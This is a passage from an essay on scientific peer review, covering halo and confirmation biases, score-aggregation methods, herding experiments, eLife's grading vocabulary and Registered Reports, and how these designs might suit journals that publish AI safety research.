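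Evidence of halo effects is clearer in related tasks. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), authors rated the reviews of their own papers. Reviews that recommended acceptance scored 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the bias appeared in every criterion. Authors have more at stake than reviewers, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary reviewing. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that paid online workers gave more similar scores to different criteria when they rated them all at once. Review forms that ask for four scores together may therefore cause some of the halo effect that separate scores are meant to reduce.

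People can still tell the criteria apart when papers are much stronger on some than on others. Bichler and Gopal describe a blind comparison in which studies by AI agents beat recent human papers on experimental rigour but lost to them on novelty and significance. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, now asks reviewers for a separate verdict and a written justification for each of soundness, significance and novelty. Having to justify each verdict should make it harder to base all three on one impression.

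Reviewers don't seem to take the criterion scores as seriously as the overall score. At ICLR 2025, 71 per cent of the reviewers who changed their overall score after authors replied changed none of their other scores. An author whose reply resolved a doubt about a proof might expect the soundness score to rise too.

### Identical scores, different verdicts

Reviewers can agree about a paper's strengths and still disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 9 out of 10 for technical quality and 5 for originality. One cares most about rigour and gives it 8 overall, while the other wants new ideas and gives it 5. Whether the paper is accepted then depends partly on which sort of reviewer it gets, a problem researchers call commensuration bias.

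AAAI, another large AI conference, tried to fix the problem in 2013 by telling reviewers how to combine their scores on eight criteria, each rated from 1 to 6. Reviewers were supposed to give a "strong accept" to any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, point out that a boring paper could qualify on clear writing alone. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

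Noothigattu and colleagues proposed learning the rule from the reviews themselves. They look for one mapping, f, that turns any set of criterion scores into an overall score. Their only requirement is that raising a criterion score must never lower the result. Among all the mappings that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest total error,

Σ |y − f(x)|,

where x stands for the criterion scores in a review, y is the overall score its author gave, and the sum runs over all reviews. The conference can then replace every y with f(x), so that reviews with the same criterion scores get the same verdict.

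In the example, the mapping must give one overall score to a paper that two reviewers scored 9 and 5. Any score from 5 to 8 produces a total error of 3, and the method breaks the tie by choosing the lowest, 5. Two reviews are too few to show a community's view. If a third reviewer gives the same criterion scores and an overall score of 7, the best answer is the median, 7, which replaces all three overall scores.

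The more familiar method of minimising squared errors would give the two reviewers' average, 6.5. But the first reviewer could then report 10 instead of 8 and pull the result up to 7.5, closer to her true score. With absolute errors, the result stays at 5 however much she exaggerates.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of error measures, only the sum of absolute errors has three desirable properties. If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the paper keeps that score. If one paper's overall scores, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as another's, it never ends up below the other. Reviewers also can't gain by misreporting their overall scores. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that they all agree on its criterion scores, so it doesn't guarantee these properties at a real conference.

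Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, an international AI conference. When it selected as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2 per cent of its choices matched the conference's and about 135 did not. They believe their selection was better because it reflects the opinion of the whole community, but they had no independent measure of quality to check this. A fairer test would be to ask specialists who didn't know either outcome to compare the papers on which the two selections differed.

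### What a shared mapping can and can't fix

Kitch and Shah used a related method on the 2026 ICLR reviews and found that reviewers don't simply add up weighted criterion scores. One more point on a criterion raised the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 10, by about 0.4 when the paper's other criteria scored 1 or 2 and by about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. A very good idea therefore adds little to the overall score of a paper that reviewers consider unsound and badly written.

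They estimate that nearly 16 per cent of decisions would change if every reviewer used the shared mapping. They assume that ICLR accepts the papers with the highest average scores, which leaves out the area chairs' judgement. In the same model, about 30 per cent of decisions would change if one randomly chosen reviewer raised or lowered their score by one step.

The 16 per cent probably includes more than differences in priorities. ICLR reviewers could give only even-numbered overall scores in 2026, but the mapping can return any value in between. A reviewer who agreed perfectly with the community might have to round 5 up to 6, and the difference would count as bias. Reviewers may also base a verdict on good reasons that don't fit any of the three criteria.

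It seems safer to use the mapping to find unusual reviews than to overwrite them. Conference chairs have done this by alerting area chairs to reviews whose overall score was far from the mapping's prediction. The area chair can then read the text and decide whether the reviewer had a good reason for the score.

Overwriting would also impose the majority's priorities on everyone. If most reviewers undervalue originality, the mapping will give it too little weight and will lower the score from a reviewer who champions an original but rough paper. Research on panels that judge funding proposals, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that panellists thought it fairer to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline than to apply one set of criteria to all. NeurIPS (2026) similarly has reviewers interpret the same form differently for different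 types of paper, for example by not penalising a theory paper for having no experiments.

A shared mapping from criterion scores to overall scores also can't correct the criterion scores themselves. If a reviewer finds catastrophic risks from AI far-fetched and gives a safety paper the lowest mark for significance, the mapping treats that mark like any other. The reviewer's disagreement with the paper's premise would then lower the overall score, even if the proofs and experiments are fine and the reviewer said so under soundness.

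### Who speaks first

After the authors reply to the first reviews, reviewers discuss the paper privately with the area chair. If reviewers herd, the person who opens the discussion might sway the others. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* describes a test of this at ICML 2020.

The researchers picked 1,544 papers that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. By then, every reviewer had submitted an independent score from 1 to 6. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, the researchers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the rest, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers each time kept the mix of participants nearly the same in the two groups. Reviewers and area chairs didn't know about the experiment.

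| | Most positive reviewer asked to start | Most negative reviewer asked to start |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Opening reviewer's average first score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Average change in reviewers' scores | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

Herding should have raised acceptance in the first group. Instead the rate was 4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.122, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher). The researchers concluded that they found no evidence of herding.

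Reviewers didn't always follow the researchers' request, which would have diluted any effect. The most positive reviewer opened 53 per cent of the discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second, so the request changed the opener for roughly 44 per cent of papers. Even if the whole effect came from those papers, the top of the confidence interval would correspond to a boost of only about 2 points. Speaking first therefore seems unlikely to give either side a large advantage, at least on papers like these.

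### Reviewers still move towards one another

Reviewers in the same trial influenced one another in a different way. Their scores for the same paper became about a fifth less spread out during the discussion, whoever opened it. Negative reviewers who opened a discussion raised their scores by 0.20 on average, and positive reviewers who did so lowered theirs by 0.10.

Other studies fit this pattern. The paper reporting the trial cites an analysis by Gao and colleagues (2019), in which reviewers moved towards the average of the initial scores, and a randomised experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in which others' opinions strongly affected experts' evaluations. Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement between reviewers at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 fell by 9 to 10 per cent after authors replied. A reviewer was more likely to raise a score if the paper's other reviewers had scored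 it higher.

The ICLR result is only a correlation. A reviewer who gave a good paper a low score because of a misunderstanding may raise it once the authors explain, whether or not the other reviewers liked the paper. Disagreement fell most, by more than 40 per cent, on the papers chosen for talks. But a paper is more likely to be chosen for a talk if its most critical reviewer raises their score, so some of that pattern comes from selection.

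Reviewers can also converge without getting closer to the truth. In a study of hospital care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), the two reviewers in each pair agreed more after discussion, but different pairs who had judged the same care agreed with each other no more than before. If discussion had helped reviewers find the right answer, the separate pairs should also have moved closer together.

These studies don't really contradict the ICML trial, because they tested whether reviewers respond to other people's opinions, while the trial tested whether it matters who speaks first. Reviewers in the trial could read all the other reviews before discussing the paper, so the opening message may have given them little new information.

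### Whether scoring first makes the difference

Independent first scores are still a plausible reason why conference reviewers differ from voters on an open site. On the news site where one planted upvote raised a comment's final rating by a quarter, many voters saw the score before they had formed an opinion. An ICML reviewer has read the paper, written an argument and chosen a score before seeing anyone else's, so they need more reason to change it than seeing that someone disagrees.

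The trial can't confirm this explanation, because reviewers in both groups scored independently first. Conferences also differ from forums in that reviewers do slower, more analytical work, only a few people judge each paper, and an area chair weighs their reasons. Any of these differences might weaken herding even if reviewers saw one another's scores from the start.

A conference could test the explanation by randomly assigning some reviewers to see either a positive or a negative existing review before they write their own, then comparing the two groups' first scores. If scores varied about as much as they did at ICML 2020, a little over 300 reviewers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a quarter-point difference. To avoid harming authors, the conference could collect these as extra reviews that don't count towards the decision.

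Independent scores are useful even if they don't prevent herding, because they record what reviewers thought before they discussed the paper. ICLR's public pages replace a reviewer's first score with the revised one, so Kargaran and colleagues could study the changes only because they had saved the originals. A conference could show both scores so that readers could distinguish a paper that four reviewers liked independently from one that three reviewers persuaded a fourth to accept.

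A forum can't ask four specialists to spend a month on every comment, but for a few important posts it could invite several readers, before comments open, to rate the argument and say whether they agree with it. The page would keep their first ratings beside any later ones, with a sentence explaining each change. For a disputed post about AI risk, it would help to know whether a critic changed her mind because of a new argument or only because everybody else seemed convinced.

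## Journals: judging methods apart from findings

Conference review forms ask for separate scores for soundness and significance, but reviewers usually see a paper's results before they give either. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and find fault with evidence against it, can then affect how they judge the method. Journals have tried to limit this bias by changing what they ask reviewers, what they publish, and when reviewers see the results.

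### One method, different results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) looked for this bias among reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists favoured rewarding children for good work, while critics had begun to argue that children lose interest in a task once the rewards stop. Mahoney wrote up an invented experiment on this question and sent it to 75 reviewers, 67 of whom replied. They all read the same introduction and method. One group of reviewers then read results that supported the behaviourist view. Another group read results that contradicted that view because two of the groups of children had been swapped. A further group of reviewers got no results.

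| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Results support behaviourism | Results contradict it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the topic about equally relevant whatever the results, but they rated the identical method much higher when they liked the results. Two more groups of reviewers read ambiguous results and mostly recommended rejection, whichever side the discussion section took. Reviewers therefore seem to have reacted more to the data than to the author's interpretation of the data.

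Mahoney had also accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript. The method described dividing eight children into groups of three. Ten of the 14 reviewers given unwelcome results pointed this out, but only three of the 12 given welcome results did.

A surprising result gives reviewers some reason to look harder, but the mistake was in every version. If reviewers check carefully only when a result surprises them, more errors will remain in papers that confirm what they believe.

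Mahoney's other main conclusion, that reviewers barely agree, is less well supported. He reported an agreement of 0.03 on the method, where 1 is perfect, although the reviewers had predicted 0.69. His figures match a statistic that measures how well the ratings distinguish the five versions of the manuscript. Since all five had the same method, this statistic would show no agreement even if the reviewers were perfectly consistent. The spread of the ratings is better evidence that they disagreed, as the standard deviation for the method was about 2 points in most groups.

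The groups were also small. The results imply that unwelcome findings lowered the method rating by anything from almost nothing to about 3.5 points.

### Later trials

In a larger trial, reviewers at two orthopaedics journals received one of two versions of a fabricated study, which found either a benefit or no difference. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that 98 per cent of reviewers at one journal recommended the positive version and 71 per cent recommended the no-difference version. At the other journal the figures were 97 and 90 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Across both journals, reviewers gave the identical methods section an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. They also found about half as many of the errors deliberately placed in the study when they read the positive version.

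In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to judge short descriptions of studies. They randomly varied whether the main effect was large or close to zero, and kept the sample size and standard error the same. Economists rated the studies with null results 0.37 standard deviations lower on quality and 0.33 lower on importance, and journal editors showed about the same bias as PhD students. In a further experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers also rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the precision was identical.

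Only 3.4 per cent of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part, and they had much less information than a reviewer with a full paper. A null result may also disappoint reviewers without contradicting anything they believe. So these two trials are good evidence that results affect how people judge a method, but only Mahoney's study directly tested the effect of results that conflicted with the reviewers' presumed views.

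Other evidence suggests a weaker bias. *Metascience on Peer Review* describes a field experiment in psychology, and Discover notes that earlier trials of this kind generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts submitted to the medical journal JAMA. After adjusting for quality, it found that positive results had 1.3 times the odds of publication, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That range includes both no bias and nearly doubled odds. Editors may also correct some of their reviewers' bias before it affects a decision.

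### PLOS ONE: leaving importance to readers

PLOS ONE, an open-access journal that began publishing in 2006, asks reviewers whether a paper's methods meet a high technical standard and whether the data support the conclusions. It does not ask them whether the findings are important, which readers can decide after publication.

Judging papers on their methods rather than their contribution, as PLOS ONE does, should help careful studies with dull results, which another journal might reject as too minor. It does less for those with unwelcome results, because PLOS ONE's reviewers still see the results before they judge the method. Mahoney's reviewers marked down the method of such papers almost as much as the contribution.

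Readers, however, get no help from the journal in choosing among thousands of sound papers. They may rely instead on citation counts or famous names, which have the same problems of popularity and status as votes on forums.

### eLife: two published grades

eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, keeps both judgements but publishes them separately. Since 2023 it has published every paper that it sends for review, together with the reviews and a short assessment by the editor and reviewers. Authors decide whether to revise the paper and when to call it final, and eLife no longer accepts or rejects anything after review.

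eLife's assessments use a fixed vocabulary, with five terms for the significance of the findings. "Useful" findings are focused in scope, "valuable" findings have implications for a subfield, and "important" findings have implications beyond a single subfield. "Fundamental" findings substantially advance understanding of major questions, and "landmark" findings have profound implications and should be widely influential.

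The table lists the six terms for the strength of the evidence. The shares come from *The eLife Model*, in which Adamson analysed 2,051 articles from 2023 and 2024.

| Strength of evidence | Meaning | Share of first versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Sets new standards for the field | Under 0.1% |
| Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art | 13.0% |
| Convincing | Appropriate, validated methods | 27.0% |
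| Solid | Broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses | 34.8% |
| Incomplete | Supports the main claims only partly | 23.2% |
| Inadequate | Doesn't support the main claims | 2.0% |

For significance, 42 per cent of first versions were "important", 37 per cent "valuable" and about 14 per cent "useful".

The changes between versions suggest that eLife's reviewers judge evidence and significance separately to some extent. The evidence grade rose for 899 articles between the first version and the last, but the significance grade rose for only 417. At least 482 articles, nearly a quarter, therefore improved on evidence without improving on significance. A new experiment can strengthen a claim without making the question more important. If a general impression determined both grades, they should have risen together more often.

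Adamson left out 516 papers that had no final version by the end of 2025, and these may have been weaker than the rest. She also left out 351 articles, about one in seven of those remaining, because editors had described the evidence with more than one term. For example, an assessment can call a paper's images compelling but its other analyses inadequate. LessWrong's agreement vote has the same difficulty with a comment that makes several claims. eLife's solution of grading each part separately seems sensible.

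### Whether readers understand the grades

Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, asked 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, to place each term on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 20 per cent put the significance terms in the intended order, and 15 per cent the evidence terms. The median was 72 for "important" and 70 for "valuable", and 75 for "convincing" and 74 for "solid". With a plainer vocabulary, running from "very low importance" to "very high importance" and from "very weak support" to "very strong support", 62 per cent put the importance terms in the intended order and 67 per cent the evidence terms.

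Participants saw the terms one at a time without definitions, so readers who look up the scale should interpret them more accurately. But "useful" got a median score of 60, and people who see only that word probably won't realise that it is the lowest grade for significance.

The negative terms are missing partly because eLife's editors still choose which submissions to review, based in part on whether the reviews will be valuable to the scientific community. In the first two years they sent about 27 per cent of submissions for review. An editor can therefore still turn away a paper because its conclusion seems implausible, and readers will never see a grade for it.

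### What eLife lost

eLife's new process conflicted with the way that Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science index, decides which papers count as peer-reviewed. In October 2024 Clarivate put eLife on hold. According to eLife, it then offered to index only the papers with evidence graded "solid" or better. Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that partially indexed journals can't have an impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Clarivate had in effect turned eLife's evidence scale back into a decision to accept or reject.

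eLife said that it "never wanted" an impact factor. Bishop (2024), in *I don't care about journal impact factors but I do care about visibility*, argued that authors would suffer more from losing their place in the index, because other researchers would have more trouble finding their papers.

Rodgers and Pattinson report that submissions to eLife fell by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from 6,396 to 2,853. They fell by 18 per cent in Britain and by 80 per cent in China. The share that editors sent for review rose from 27 to 35 per cent, which Rodgers and Pattinson take as a sign that eLife mainly lost weaker papers. The share could also have risen because editors had fewer papers to choose from and lowered their standards.

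The grades seem to support eLife's interpretation. eLife's *Scientific Publishing* describes the distribution of grades as "remarkably similar" before and after the loss. But if reviewers judge each paper against the others they see in eLife, the distribution could stay the same while the quality of the papers changed. A better check would be to have outside specialists grade a mixture of papers from both years with the dates removed.

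### Registered Reports: deciding before the results

In a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the results exist. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis before collecting data. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. At Stage 2, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, but they can't reject the paper because they dislike the result. Mahoney had proposed a similar approach in 1977, in which referees would judge a study's relevance and method without seeing its results.

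Hardwicke and colleagues' study of eLife's terms went through this kind of review. The researchers submitted their plan in June 2023 to Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews such plans. Eleven weeks later, Field and Chambers (2023) recommended it on the service's behalf in *Understanding the validity of standardised language in research evaluation*. The researchers then collected all their data in two days.

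*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect would have supported only about 80 per cent of them. Researchers or journals must therefore have left out many negative results, unless ordinary studies were far more sensitive than is typical in psychology.

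Some of the gap has a more innocent explanation. More than half of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original result. But even among those that tested new hypotheses, only half got a positive result.

Fewer positive results would be little use if the studies were worse. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers without being told which were which. On a scale of differences from −4 to +4, Registered Reports scored 0.99 higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.66 higher for overall quality. They also scored 0.13 higher for novelty, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so there was no clear sign that reviewing plans first had made the research less original.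 However, the researchers who wrote Registered Reports had chosen the format themselves, and more careful people may be more likely to choose it.

A subtler drawback is the effect on which questions people study. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) uses a mathematical model to show that reviewers who see only a plan favour different questions from reviewers who see results. Suppose reviewers give a hypothesis a 5 per cent chance of being true, a researcher gives it 60 per cent, and a study would settle the matter. The reviewers expect the result to move their belief by 9.5 percentage points on average, because it will probably only fall from 5 to 0. The researcher expects the result to move the reviewers' belief by 59 points. If the reviewers gave another hypothesis a 50 per cent chance, a study of it would move their belief by 50 points either way, so they would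 prefer that plan.

A Registered Report requires the researcher to persuade sceptical reviewers that her question is worth asking before she runs the study, whereas under ordinary review she could run it first and submit a surprising result. The format keeps reviewers' opinion of the results out of the decision, but their opinion of the hypothesis can still affect it.

### Planned experiments in AI safety

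Registered Reports would be most useful in AI safety when somebody has a stake in the outcome. If a company wanted to test whether a new training method makes its models less deceptive, reviewers could approve the prompts and the measure of deception before the test was run. The journal's decision to publish would then not depend on whether the method worked, although the company could still withdraw the paper.

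Eleven weeks is a long wait in a field where a model can be out of date within months. Reviewers could approve a procedure instead of a test of one named model, and the researchers could then apply it to whichever model was current when they received approval.

Cheating is also easier in language model research than in medicine. A researcher can run an experiment in an afternoon, see the result and then submit a "plan" that she knows will work. Requiring her to use a model released after Stage 1 would prevent most of this and would also show whether the finding applies to more than one model.

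For finished experiments, a journal could use Mahoney's simpler idea and send reviewers the paper without its results. They would grade the method, then read the rest and explain any change to the grade. This adds little delay, but it doesn't stop authors from leaving out experiments that failed. Reviewers may also dislike it, and one of Mahoney's complained about having to read half an article.

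### Conceptual arguments

None of this works for an essay arguing that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power. The essay has no results to withhold, and reviewers need to see its conclusion to judge whether the argument succeeds.

The Alignment Journal, a new venue for research on making AI systems do what people intend, will face this problem. It began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. *The Alignment Journal* lists its criteria as correctness, insight and value to at least some researchers. The journal welcomes negative results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", but sends papers that are merely correct to other venues. It is stricter than PLOS ONE, so a sound paper can still be rejected because a reviewer doesn't think it matters.

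Whether a proof is correct has little to do with whether the reviewer likes the theorem. But the journal also requires arguments to be sound, and philosophers call an argument sound only if its premises are true. A reviewer who rejects a premise about future AI systems would then have to call the paper incorrect, which makes agreement part of the test. The journal could avoid this by asking separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the author gives good reasons for the premises, and whether the reviewer believes them. Only the last question measures agreement, and the journal could leave it out of the decision.

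According to *An Alignment Journal*, a reviewer will write a public "reviewer abstract" for each accepted paper, describing its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The journal doesn't plan to publish separate grades. The 2025 ODYSSEY conference tried this format first, and told reviewers to avoid an overall verdict and to describe a weakness instead of calling something weak. In one abstract, the reviewer warns that a decision theory paper's theorems rest on strong assumptions and that its framework suits one school of thought better than its rivals. A reader from another school can see where she would disagree and still decide that the paper is worth reading.

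Such an abstract contains more information than a word like "solid", but papers can't be sorted by it. Authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw their paper, which gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism. Rejected papers get no abstract, so readers won't see how reviewers treated the arguments they found least convincing.

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, comes closer to eLife's approach. *Just Ask the Model* describes The Unjournal's seven ratings, each with a 90 per cent interval, and notes that The Unjournal does not accept or reject work. *Public Research Evaluation*, also from The Unjournal, shows separate ratings for evidence, methods, contribution to knowledge and relevance to global priorities. In *Team Discussion* (2026), The Unjournal's staff asked whether to set up a faster track for AI governance and cover more technical safety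 research. One candidate was a post in which the philosopher Toby Ord inferred the limits of a training method from published charts. Evaluators could check each step of that inference and rate it separately from the conclusion, which is harder with an argument about systems that don't exist yet.
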